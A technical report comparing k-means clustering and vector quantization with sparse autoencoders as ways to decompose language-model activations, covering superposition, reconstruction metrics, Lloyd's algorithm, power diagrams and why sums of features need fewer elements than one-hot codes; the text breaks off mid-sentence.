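# Clustering and vector quantization as one-hot alternatives to sparse autoencoders

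## Activations, features and dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders, k-means clustering and vector quantization can all describe a neural network's internal states using a fixed vocabulary of vectors. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, mostly use sparse autoencoders, which represent each state as a sum of several vectors from the vocabulary. Clustering and vector quantization represent each state with a single vector.

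A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents every token as a vector of numbers called an activation. The model's design fixes the vector's length, $d$. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) trains sparse autoencoders on language models with $d$ from 2,048 to 5,120, so each activation is a point in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The methods in this report differ in what they assume about how these points are arranged.

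### Neurons and superposition

The obvious way to read an activation is one coordinate at a time, but one coordinate can have several unrelated meanings, and one meaning can be spread across several coordinates. Researchers call a coordinate a neuron, at least in layers where the architecture treats coordinates individually. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts how OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for single neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 and soon ran into neurons with no single meaning, which are called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The same model clearly represented Arabic script, but no single neuron stood for it. The direction that tracked Arabic drew noticeably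 on 27 neurons, so reading the model neuron by neuron would have missed it.

The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the hypothesis takes each feature to have its own direction in activation space. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each scaled by how strongly the feature is present. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$, so a network can represent far more features than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like faint activity in others. This interference stays low as long as few features are active together. In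 one of the paper's experiments, a small network had two dimensions in which to represent five features. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but kept all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a colour example to show why sparsity matters for decoding. Red, green and blue are unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart, with red at $(1, 0)$. A dark red made only of one third red lands at $(1/3, 0)$. So does a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because the green and blue together cancel two thirds of the red. The colour therefore can't be determined from the point alone. If at most two of the three primaries may be present, every point corresponds to exactly one colour, but salmon can no longer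 be represented because it needs all three.

Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far their toy results carry over to real networks. There is decent evidence that real networks represent inputs as sums of features. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) added an image network's vectors for a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and got something close to its vector for a picture containing both. This result does not show that there are more features than dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note recent work on interpretable features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

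### Encoders, decoders and the sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of unknown directions, the task is to find those directions. A dictionary is a fixed set of $N$ vectors, called elements, that an algorithm learns from a large sample of activations. An encoder maps an activation $x$ to $N$ weights, most of them zero. A decoder multiplies each element by its weight and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

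A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns both maps together, as a network with one hidden layer. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write it,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

Here $z$ is the list of $N$ weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the dictionary elements. The vectors $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are learned offsets. Training minimises

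$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1 .$$

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. The penalty also shrinks the weights that should stay large.

Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by dropping the penalty and imposing sparsity directly. Their TopK encoder,

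$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big),$$

keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero, and the loss is then just the squared error. The number of active elements becomes something the researcher chooses in advance, which is convenient for comparing methods.

$N$ is usually much larger than $d$. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues used up to 16 million elements on GPT-4. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries have roughly 32,000 to 128,000 elements, 16 to 64 times the dimension of the activations, and $k$ is 50 or 100. Both values of $k$ are within the range of 20 to 200 active elements that *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for SAEs, describes as typical.

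### One label or three features

When $k = 1$, exactly one dictionary element is active, and the code is called one-hot. In its plain form the element has no weight, so the reconstruction is the element itself. K-means clustering builds such a dictionary by grouping nearby activations and using each group's mean, or centroid, as an element. Vector quantization calls the dictionary a codebook and its elements codes. (The k in "k-means" is the number of clusters, so it corresponds to $N$ here, not $k$.) A TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ is slightly more expressive than either method because it can still scale its one active element by a continuous weight, called the amplitude.

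In the French sentence *Elle a une voiture verte* ("She has a green car"), an SAE might describe the activation at *verte* with three active elements, one for French text, one for colours and one for adjectives. A one-hot dictionary uses a single element, which represents the whole combination, "French colour adjective", if the dictionary is fine-grained enough. At *green* in the English sentence, the SAE's colour and adjective elements would still be active without the French one, while the one-hot code would switch to a different element. The choice of one-hot elements alone would not show that both words are colours. The dictionary would also need another element for the noun in *le vert* ("the green"), and one for every further combination of language, meaning and part of speech.

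The sentence is idealised, but its parts have counterparts in real models. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports SAE features tied to particular languages, including French. Removing a language's features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had far less effect on the others. *unsupervised feature discovery via simple clustering* describes a k-means dictionary for a Qwen model in which one of 64 coarse clusters collected adjectives. At 2,048 clusters, the word "in" had separate clusters for its use after a verb, in medical text and at the start of a sentence, so each of these labels combines the word with its context.

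*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) draws the same contrast with coloured shapes, an example borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. A local code has one unit for each pair, such as "red circle". A compositional code has separate units for colours and shapes, so it needs fewer units and a person can understand it piece by piece. The local code's advantage is that a later neuron can use a weighted sum of its units to fire for black circles and white triangles but not for white circles or black triangles. No weighted sum of separate colour and shape units can do that. Olah also points out that a linear classifier trained to detect red would succeed on the local code, even though no unit in it means "red". Being able to read a property from an activation therefore does not show whether a local or compositional description suits the activation better.

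Separate elements are most obviously useful for changing what a model does. In one case from *Qwen-Scope*, a model given an English prompt began mixing Chinese into its answer. *Qwen-Scope* identified a strongly active Chinese-language feature, and suppressing it restored the intended English response. A one-hot code has no separate language component to suppress, so one can only swap the whole label for another, which also changes everything else bundled with the language.

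A unit can have several meanings even when it is the only one active, and so can each part of a sum. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which four mutually exclusive features each predict a different next token and the network has one on-off neuron. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. This argument depends on the next-token loss and does not necessarily apply to a dictionary fitted afterwards by squared error.

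SAEs can also fail through what Karvonen and colleagues call feature absorption. When one property implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal", an SAE can use one fewer active element by representing both properties with the specific element and leaving the general one off. An element for words starting with S might then fire on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason. In the French example, an element for *verte* could absorb "French", and the separate French element would not fire on that word. Pressure for sparsity can therefore make some SAE elements bundle several properties together, as a single label does.

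### What a good reconstruction is worth

The commonest score for any of these dictionaries is explained variance:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no better than guessing the mean every time. The formula needs nothing from the dictionary except $\hat{x}$, so it applies equally to a centroid and to a sum of a hundred elements.

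The fraction of variance explained can greatly overstate how well a dictionary reconstructs activations. In many language models, a few extremely large activation values put nearly all the variance along one direction, so a dictionary that reconstructs this direction accurately scores well regardless of what else it misses. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction.

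A more demanding test is to put $\hat{x}$ back into the model in place of $x$, let the remaining layers run, and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Delisle and Tan report the plain rise in loss. Karvonen and colleagues use a ratio, loss recovered:

$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\mathrm{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H_{\mathrm{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary loss, $H^*$ the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ the loss after replacing the activation with zeros. The ratio is 1 if the substitution does no harm. Zeroing an activation is so destructive, however, that mediocre reconstructions look excellent beside it. The 16-million-element SAE for GPT-4 scored 98.2% on this kind of measure. Gao and colleagues preferred to state the result another way: with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of its computing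 budget.

Perfect reconstruction does not show that a dictionary explains anything. Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both illustrate this with a one-hot code, in which only one element is active at a time. With unlimited elements, a dictionary used this way can reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping an element for every point in the space, but it is then just a list of the data. Bricken and colleagues also want a person to be able to say when an element is active and what it does to the rest of the network, and they want the elements together to account for a good part of what the layer does. They looked for a single number that would capture these criteria and did not find one.

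The gap also shows up in dictionaries of ordinary size. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them. On real language models, they compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or firing patterns were constrained to random values. They used an automated interpretability test, which checks whether a language model can predict from a short description where an element fires. The constrained versions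 scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90, so readable elements do not prove that a decomposition is correct either.

All this makes a single label a serious alternative to a sum of features. Naming one element out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, while naming 50 takes about 536 bits, before counting their amplitudes. With so many more bits, the sum should reconstruct activations better. Its added complexity is justified only if the extra elements also pick out things the network represents separately, as French and colour seem to be at *verte*.

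## K-means as a dictionary with one active element

K-means needs only distances and averages to build a one-hot dictionary. Given $n$ activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and a dictionary size $N$, it looks for the centroids $c_1, \dots, c_N$ with the smallest total squared error,

$$\phi = \sum_{r=1}^{n} \min_{i}\, \|x_r - c_i\|_2^2 .$$

The k-means objective $\phi$ is the sum of each activation's squared distance to its nearest centroid. Lowering $\phi$ is the same as raising explained variance, because the other quantity in the formula for explained variance, the spread of the data around its mean, does not depend on the dictionary.

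### Lloyd's algorithm

Finding the best possible centroids is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact method. The usual substitute is Lloyd's algorithm, which its inventor proposed as a way of turning signals into digital codes. Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006), in *k-means++*, set it out in four steps:

1. Choose $N$ starting centroids, typically $N$ data points picked at random.
2. Assign every point to its nearest centroid.
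3. Move each centroid to the mean of the points assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no assignment changes.

Take six points in the plane, with $N = 2$ and starting centroids at $(0,0)$ and $(3,1)$. Step 2 compares squared distances:

| Point | To $(0,0)$ | To $(3,1)$ | Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 10 | first |
| $(0,2)$ | 4 | 10 | first |
| $(3,1)$ | 10 | 0 | second |
| $(10,0)$ | 100 | 50 | second |
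| $(10,2)$ | 104 | 50 | second |
| $(13,1)$ | 170 | 100 | second |

The total error is $0 + 4 + 0 + 50 + 50 + 100 = 204$. Step 3 moves the centroids to the two cluster means, $(0,1)$ and $(9,1)$, and the error drops to 58. In the next iteration, $(3,1)$ joins the first cluster, because its squared distance to the first centroid is 9 and to the second is 36. The centroids move to $(1,1)$ and $(11,1)$, the error falls to 16, and after that nothing changes. The total squared distance of the six points from their overall mean is 166, so two centroids explain about 90% of the variance.

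Neither step can raise the error. In step 2 a point either keeps its centroid or moves to a nearer one. For step 3, if a group $S$ of points has mean $m$ and $z$ is any other point, then

$$\sum_{x \in S} \|x - z\|_2^2 = \sum_{x \in S} \|x - m\|_2^2 + |S|\,\|m - z\|_2^2 ,$$

so no other position for the centroid does better than the mean. In the example, the second centroid started at a squared distance of 36 from the mean of its four points, and moving it there removed $4 \times 36 = 144$ from the error. Since the error keeps falling and there are only finitely many ways to assign the points, the algorithm must stop.

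### Starting points and local optima

K-means can converge to a poor solution. Suppose the data are four points at the corners of a rectangle, $(0,0)$, $(0,2)$, $(10,0)$ and $(10,2)$, and the two centroids start at the left-hand corners. Each right-hand corner then joins the cluster of the left-hand corner at the same height. The centroids move to $(5,0)$ and $(5,2)$ and stay there, with a total squared error of 100. Splitting the points into left and right would give an error of 4, and lengthening the rectangle makes the ratio between the two errors arbitrarily large. Two of the six possible pairs of starting corners lead to the worse solution.

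Arthur and Vassilvitskii's remedy, k-means++, spreads out the starting centroids. It picks the first uniformly at random and each later one with probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest centroid already chosen. If the first pick is $(0,0)$, the other corners have squared distances of 4, 100 and 104, so the chance of picking the other left-hand corner next is $4/208$, or about 2%, instead of the one in three that uniform sampling would give.

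Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that, with these starts, the expected error is at most $8(\ln N + 2)$ times the best possible. For a dictionary of 32,768 elements the factor is about 99, which is a weak guarantee, though random starts have none. In their experiments, k-means++ improved on random starts by much more than the guarantee suggests. On 10,000 artificial points scattered around 10 well-separated centres, Lloyd's algorithm with random starts averaged an error of 10,898 over 20 trials, while k-means++ averaged 5.1. Random starts tended to leave two groups sharing one centroid, and the later steps could not separate them. On about 494,000 records from an intrusion-detection dataset, k-means++ reduced the average error by a factor of 15 to 660, depending on $N$.

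Lloyd's algorithm can stop at a solution that a small change would improve, although textbooks usually say that it reaches a local optimum. Li, Metel and Takeda (2025) give a counterexample in *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees*, with five points on a line at $-4$, $-2$, $0$, $1.5$ and $2.5$, and starting centroids at $0$ and $2.5$. The algorithm stops with centroids at $-2$ and $2$ and an error of 8.5. The point at $0$ is then equally far from both centroids, and the tie-breaking rule leaves it in the left cluster. Shifting any fraction of it to the right cluster would lower the error, and moving it entirely would lower the error to 5.17.

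Exact ties like this should be rare among real activations, which are long vectors of decimals. A stricter test asks whether moving one whole point would help once both means have adjusted. For squared distance, moving $x$ from cluster $a$, with $n_a$ points, to cluster $b$, with $n_b$, lowers the error whenever

$$\frac{n_b}{n_b + 1}\|x - c_b\|_2^2 < \frac{n_a}{n_a - 1}\|x - c_a\|_2^2 .$$

In the rectangle example, this test moves $(0,0)$ to the upper cluster, which lowers the error from 100 to about 69, and ordinary Lloyd steps then lower it to 4. Li and colleagues add a similar check to the algorithm and find lower errors on artificial and real data. In a cluster of a thousand points, the two fractions are within about 0.1% of 1, so the check matters mainly for small clusters.

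K-means can produce many different dictionaries depending on its initialization, so a cluster that appears in only one run is weak evidence that the network represents anything in particular.

### The same thing written as an autoencoder

K-means has no neural network in it, but it has an encoder and a decoder. Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, write them out in order to compare k-means with SAEs. Let $R_i$ be the region of activation space nearest to centroid $c_i$, and let $e_i$ be the list of $N$ numbers with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The encoder and decoder are

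$$f_{\mathrm{enc}}(x) = e_i \ \text{ for } x \in R_i, \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, f_{\mathrm{enc}}(x),$$

where the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ are the centroids. Multiplying a matrix by $e_i$ picks out its $i$-th column, so $\hat{x} = c_i$ everywhere in $R_i$. The squared reconstruction error is then

$$\sum_{r=1}^{n} \|x_r - \hat{x}_r\|_2^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{x_r \in R_i} \|x_r - c_i\|_2^2 ,$$

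which is the k-means objective $\phi$. The encoder is piecewise constant, meaning that its output stays the same throughout a region and jumps at the boundary, while the decoder is linear, as in an SAE. For the six points above, the decoder is

$$W_{\mathrm{dec}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 11 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

and the encoder sends the first three points to $(1,0)$ and the other three to $(0,1)$.

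*Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes K-means as an approximate matrix factorisation of the data into a dictionary and a table of codes, where each code has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Step 2 of Lloyd's algorithm finds the best codes for a fixed dictionary, and step 3 finds the best dictionary for fixed codes.

The k-means encoder is also closer to an SAE's than it looks. Expanding the squared distance gives

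$$\|x - c_i\|_2^2 = \|x\|_2^2 - 2\big(c_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c_i\|_2^2\big).$$

The term $\|x\|_2^2$ in the squared distance $\|x - c_i\|_2^2$ is the same for every centroid $c_i$, so the nearest centroid is the one with the largest score $c_i \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\|c_i\|_2^2$. That score is a linear function of $x$ plus an offset, like the numbers an SAE encoder computes before applying ReLU or TopK. K-means replaces the largest score with 1 and the others with 0.

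### What an amplitude adds

A TopK autoencoder with $k = 1$ also selects the element with the largest score, but it scales that element by the score. Its reconstruction is $\hat{x} = b_{\mathrm{pre}} + z_i w_i$, where $w_i$ is the chosen decoder element and $z_i$ is its amplitude. The SAE can therefore output any point on $N$ rays that start at $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$, while k-means can output only $N$ points.

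In the colour example from the previous section, suppose a k-means dictionary has centroids at red, green, blue and black, with red at $(1,0)$ and black at the origin. Dark red, at $(1/3, 0)$, is nearer to black than to red, so k-means labels it "black", with a squared error of $1/9$. An SAE with elements for the three primaries and $b_{\mathrm{pre}} = 0$ represents it as red with amplitude $1/3$, with zero error. K-means could match this only by adding centroids for several shades of red.

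The reconstructions lie on rays because amplitudes cannot be negative. Gao and colleagues apply a ReLU in their code to guarantee this, although they found that it hardly affects training. *AbsTopK* (2025) explains why. When $k$ is much smaller than $N$, at least $k$ scores are normally non-negative, so the largest $k$ are non-negative even without the ReLU. Picking the score with the largest absolute value and keeping its sign would instead let each element cover a whole line. Cyan, which is full green plus full blue, lies at $(-1,0)$ and would become "red" with amplitude $-1$. This saves an element, but the "red" label then has two opposite meanings.

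Allowing an amplitude also changes how one should fit the dictionary. Schnass (2014), in *Local Identification of Overcomplete Dictionaries*, treats vector quantization as an extreme case of dictionary learning in which the one non-zero weight must equal 1 but the elements may have any length. If the weight is free, an element's length no longer matters, so researchers usually fix it at 1. The best element for a group of points is then the direction along which the group has the largest total squared projection (its leading singular vector), rather than the mean. K-SVD uses this update and extends it to several active elements.

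In principle, a variable amplitude cannot make reconstruction worse. For any k-means dictionary, an SAE can have one element pointing from $b_{\mathrm{pre}}$ towards each centroid. Each centroid then lies on a ray, and the closest point on that ray to $x$ is at least as near as the centroid. If the encoder always finds the best ray and amplitude, the SAE's error is no higher than that of k-means with the same $N$.

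K-means compares $x$ with every centroid, so it always finds the nearest. An SAE's encoder uses a learned linear map, which does not necessarily find the best ray and amplitude. *AbsTopK* presents this map as a way to avoid a hard joint optimisation over codes and dictionary. If each encoder row equals its unit-length decoder element, the largest score belongs to the best ray and equals the best amplitude. Gao and colleagues initialise the encoder this way, but the encoder and decoder can diverge during training.

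Suppose the decoder elements are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the encoder rows are $(1,0)$ and $(0,2)$. For $x = (3,2)$ the scores are 3 and 4, so the second element is selected with an amplitude of 4. This gives $\hat{x} = (0,4)$, with a squared error of 13. The first element would have given $(3,0)$, with a squared error of 4. The score determines both which element is selected and its amplitude, so an encoder row that is too long can lead to the wrong element being selected with too large an amplitude.

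The dictionary and the encoder can be chosen separately. In *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, Coates and Ng (2011) measured how much each choice matters. They learned dictionaries of 1,600 elements from small image patches, encoded images with them, and trained a linear classifier on the codes to recognise ten kinds of object. One dictionary came from gain-shape vector quantization, which describes each input as a single element multiplied by an amplitude. Another came from sparse coding, which describes each input as a weighted sum of a few elements, as an SAE does, but finds the weights by solving an optimisation problem for every input.

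| Dictionary learned with | Encoded with one element | Encoded with sparse coding |
|---|---|---|
| One active element | 71.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse coding | 70.8% | 78.5% |
| Randomly chosen patches | 70.1% | 76.6% |

Encoding each patch with several elements instead of one improved accuracy by more than six percentage points with every dictionary. Replacing the one-element dictionary with the sparse-coding one made almost no difference. For this task, then, the one-element method learned good enough elements, but describing each patch with only one of them lowered accuracy. Image classification accuracy is little direct evidence about interpreting language models, but these results suggest that a poor result for k-means does not necessarily mean its centroids are poor directions.

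### Comparing directions only

Spherical k-means drops length altogether. Schubert, Lang and Feher (2021), in *Accelerating Spherical k-Means*, describe the standard version, which Dhillon and Modha popularised for grouping text documents. It first scales every data vector to length 1. It then assigns each vector to the centroid with which it has the largest cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. Because the mean of several unit vectors is usually shorter than 1, the averaging step also rescales each new centroid to unit length. For unit vectors $x$ and $c$,

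$$\cos(x, c) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - c\|_2^2 ,$$

so the largest cosine and the smallest distance pick out the same centroid. Apart from the rescaling, the algorithm is Lloyd's.

Subtracting the mean activation before normalising helps when the data has a large common offset. The vectors $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ look almost identical, with a cosine of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, $(10, 0)$, gives $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, which have a cosine of $-1$.

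In ordinary k-means, squared error gives the longest vectors the most influence on the centroids. Normalising gives every activation equal influence, but one direction can still have far more variance than the others. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* illustrates this with 256 centroids for 400,000 image patches. On raw patches, k-means produced mostly blurry, slowly varying patterns, because these hold most of an image's energy. After suitable preprocessing, the same algorithm found Gabor features, small striped patterns that respond to edges. The features k-means appears to discover can therefore depend heavily on how one scales the data.

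Normalising discards a vector's length, which may carry information about how strongly a feature is present. Dark red at $(1/3,0)$ and pure red at $(1,0)$ both normalise to $(1,0)$, so spherical k-means gives them the same label, which is arguably right, but loses the difference in strength. A $k = 1$ SAE gives them the same label and keeps the strength as its amplitude. Normalising also pushes apart very short vectors that were close together. For example, $(0.01, 0)$ and $(0, 0.01)$ are both nearly black, but they normalise to perpendicular unit vectors.

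*Directional Statistics in Machine Learning* (2016) recommends cosine-based methods for data in which direction matters more than magnitude, and gives text documents as the classic example. Whether this is true of activations has to be tested. Using unit vectors also affects the scores, because the error then ignores mistakes in length. Gao and colleagues subtract from each activation the average of its own coordinates and scale it to unit length before computing the SAE's reconstruction error, so their figures are not directly comparable with k-means results on raw activations.

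### Voronoi cells and power diagrams

K-means divides space into a Voronoi diagram, where each cell contains the points closer to one centroid than to any other. The boundary between two neighbouring cells is flat and runs halfway between their centroids. For centroids at $(1,1)$ and $(11,1)$, the boundary is the vertical line $x = 6$. Boundaries of this kind make each cell convex, so if two activations have the same label, so does every point on the straight line between them.

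*Machine learning in acoustics* (2019) compares k-means with a dictionary whose elements have amplitudes, using random points in the plane. Five k-means centroids divide the plane into polygons, while five elements with amplitudes divide it into wedges that meet at the origin. In spherical k-means, the boundaries also pass through the origin.

Budd and colleagues describe the regions of every TopK SAE with one construction, the power diagram. It gives each centroid $\mu_i$ a weight $\alpha_i$, and the $i$-th cell is the set of points $x$ with

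$$\|x - \mu_i\|_2^2 - \alpha_i < \|x - \mu_j\|_2^2 - \alpha_j \quad \text{for all } j \neq i .$$

Raising a centroid's weight enlarges its cell. If the centroid at $(1,1)$ has weight 20 and the one at $(11,1)$ has weight 0, the boundary between them moves from $x = 6$ to $x = 7$ but remains a vertical line. With a weight of 120, the boundary moves to $x = 12$, so the first centroid's cell contains the second centroid. If the weights are equal, they cancel and the result is a Voronoi diagram.

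To find the power diagram of a TopK SAE, write its scores as $w_i \cdot x + b_i$, where $w_i$ is now the $i$-th row of the encoder and $b_i$ includes any offset. Setting $\mu_i = w_i$ and $\alpha_i = 2b_i + \|w_i\|_2^2$ gives

$$w_i \cdot x + b_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|x\|_2^2 - \big(\|x - \mu_i\|_2^2 - \alpha_i\big)\Big),$$

so the largest score belongs to the smallest weighted distance. For $k = 1$ the cells are exactly those of this power diagram. The k-means encoder has $b_i = -\tfrac{1}{2}\|c_i\|_2^2$, which makes every weight zero. The centroids of an SAE's power diagram come from the encoder alone, and the decoder elements that rebuild the activation can lie somewhere else entirely. In k-means the same vectors do both jobs.

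When $k$ is larger, the SAE has a cell for each *set* of $k$ elements. The cell for a set $S$ contains the points at which every element in $S$ has a smaller weighted distance than every element outside it. This is a $k$-th order power diagram, and Budd and colleagues prove that TopK SAEs produce exactly these diagrams. The number of cells is the number of ways to choose $k$ elements from $N$. For $N = 100$,

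$$\binom{100}{1} = 100, \qquad \binom{100}{2} = \frac{100 \cdot 99}{2} = 4{,}950, \qquad \binom{100}{3} = \frac{100 \cdot 99 \cdot 98}{6} = 161{,}700 .$$

These counts are upper limits, because some sets may never be selected for any input. If 100 equally weighted centroids lie along a line, the two nearest to any point on the line are neighbours, so only 99 of the 4,950 pairs occur on it. In a space of at least 100 dimensions, 100 linearly independent encoder rows can produce any combination of scores, so every cell exists, but real activations may fall into only a small fraction of the cells.

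Within a cell, k-means gives every point the same output, whereas an SAE's output varies with $x$ along the $k$ active elements. On 100 points drawn from three clusters in the plane, Budd and colleagues found that TopK SAEs consistently had a lower squared error than k-means.

An SAE gets all these cells from only $N$ decoder vectors, because the cells share them. With $N = 100$ and $k = 2$, each vector is used in 99 of the 4,950 cells. K-means would need 4,950 centroids to have as many cells, or about 10 million numbers when $d = 2{,}048$, compared with roughly 410,000 for the SAE's encoder and decoder together. Sharing also lets a vector keep one meaning in many contexts. Budd and colleagues show that the most accurate autoencoder of this general kind would give every cell its own directions, but a weight in one cell would then be unrelated to the corresponding weight in another.

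Sharing elements across inputs also restricts what an SAE can reconstruct. K-means can place the centroid for "French colour adjective" anywhere, while an SAE has to build that reconstruction from the same elements it uses for other French words and other colours. If the network represents some combinations as something other than a sum of these shared elements, a separate centroid can fit them better.

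## Why independent features multiply the clusters needed

A one-hot dictionary needs an element for every combination of features it is to tell apart, while a sum needs only an element for every feature. Take an activation

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i f_i ,$$

where $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $s_i$ is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. The $m$ directions are enough to rebuild every such $x$ as a sum. If the features are independent, all $2^m$ patterns of presence and absence occur, and unless two patterns happen to land on the same point, an exact one-hot dictionary needs $2^m$ centroids. That is 1,024 for ten features, and each further feature doubles it.

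Sparsity reduces the number of patterns. If exactly 3 of 100 features are present on every input, there are 161,700 patterns instead of $2^{100}$. If 20 independent features are each present 5% of the time, the 1,351 patterns with at most three features cover 98% of inputs, so a modest dictionary would be enough. But the number is still too large when many features are present together. There are about $2^{536}$ ways to choose 50 elements from 32,768, and no training set could contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

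Features that vary in strength are harder to represent than on-off features. Two features whose strengths vary independently fill a quarter of a plane, which neither a finite set of points nor the rays of a $k = 1$ autoencoder can cover. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove more generally, in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, that if every set of $K$ features occurs with freely varying strengths, no dictionary that uses fewer than $K$ elements at a time can be exact, whatever its size.

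### Local and distributed representations

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart made this argument in their 1986 chapter *Distributed Representations*, long before sparse autoencoders. They contrast a local representation, which has one unit for each entity, with a distributed one, in which each entity is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. One of their examples is the position of a dot in a plane. With a separate unit for every small square, 10,000 units can distinguish 100 positions along each axis. If half the units encode horizontal position and half encode vertical position, the same 10,000 can distinguish 5,000 positions along each axis. For a feature with $q$ continuous properties, the accuracy of the local scheme grows only as the $q$-th root of the number of units, so a million units can distinguish just ten values of each of six properties.

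The chapter also describes a drawback of using separate units for horizontal and vertical position. If two dots appear at once, the active units indicate two horizontal and two vertical positions but not which belong together. Having a unit for each combination of positions solves this binding problem. That is a good reason to want some elements that represent combinations, but it doesn't favour a one-hot code, because two dots still activate two units.

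Local representations also share nothing between similar entities. If a network with distributed representations learns that chimpanzees like onions, its prediction that gorillas like them automatically becomes a little stronger, because the patterns for the two species overlap. A network with one unit per species needs an extra mechanism to transfer that knowledge. K-means labels have the same drawback, so separate labels for *verte* and *green* would not show that both words are colours.

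Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) estimate in *Representation Learning* that clustering and other one-hot methods need on the order of $N$ parameters, and possibly as many examples, to distinguish $N$ regions of the input space. With a similar number of parameters, sparse coding and autoencoders can distinguish up to about $2^k$ regions, where $k$ is the number of active elements, because they reuse each parameter on inputs that are not near each other. For a sparse code, $2^k$ is conservative because it doesn't count the different choices of which $k$ elements are active. With 3 of 100 elements active, $2^k$ is 8, but there are 161,700 ways to choose the 3 elements.

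Bengio and colleagues say that the gap remains exponential even when an input can belong partly to several clusters, as in a mixture model. They cite *When Does a Mixture of Products Contain a Product of Mixtures?* (2012), in which Montúfar and Morton study restricted Boltzmann machines. In these networks, a layer of on-off hidden units shapes the probabilities of the visible variables. A machine with $m$ hidden units is a mixture of $2^m$ simple distributions, one for each pattern of the hidden units, so each added unit doubles the number of components.

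### Twenty features and 16,384 clusters

In practice, a dictionary doesn't have to be exact, so we can ask how much a one-hot dictionary of manageable size would miss. Suppose there are 20 independent features on perpendicular unit directions, each present half the time. Each feature contributes a variance of $\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{4}$, for a total of 5. Summing up to 20 elements, one per feature, can reconstruct all 1,048,576 possible points.

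Now take a one-hot dictionary with $16{,}384 = 2^{14}$ elements. Give it one centroid for each pattern of the first 14 features, and set the other six coordinates of every centroid to their average, $\tfrac{1}{2}$. The first 14 features then have no error and the last six keep all their variance, so

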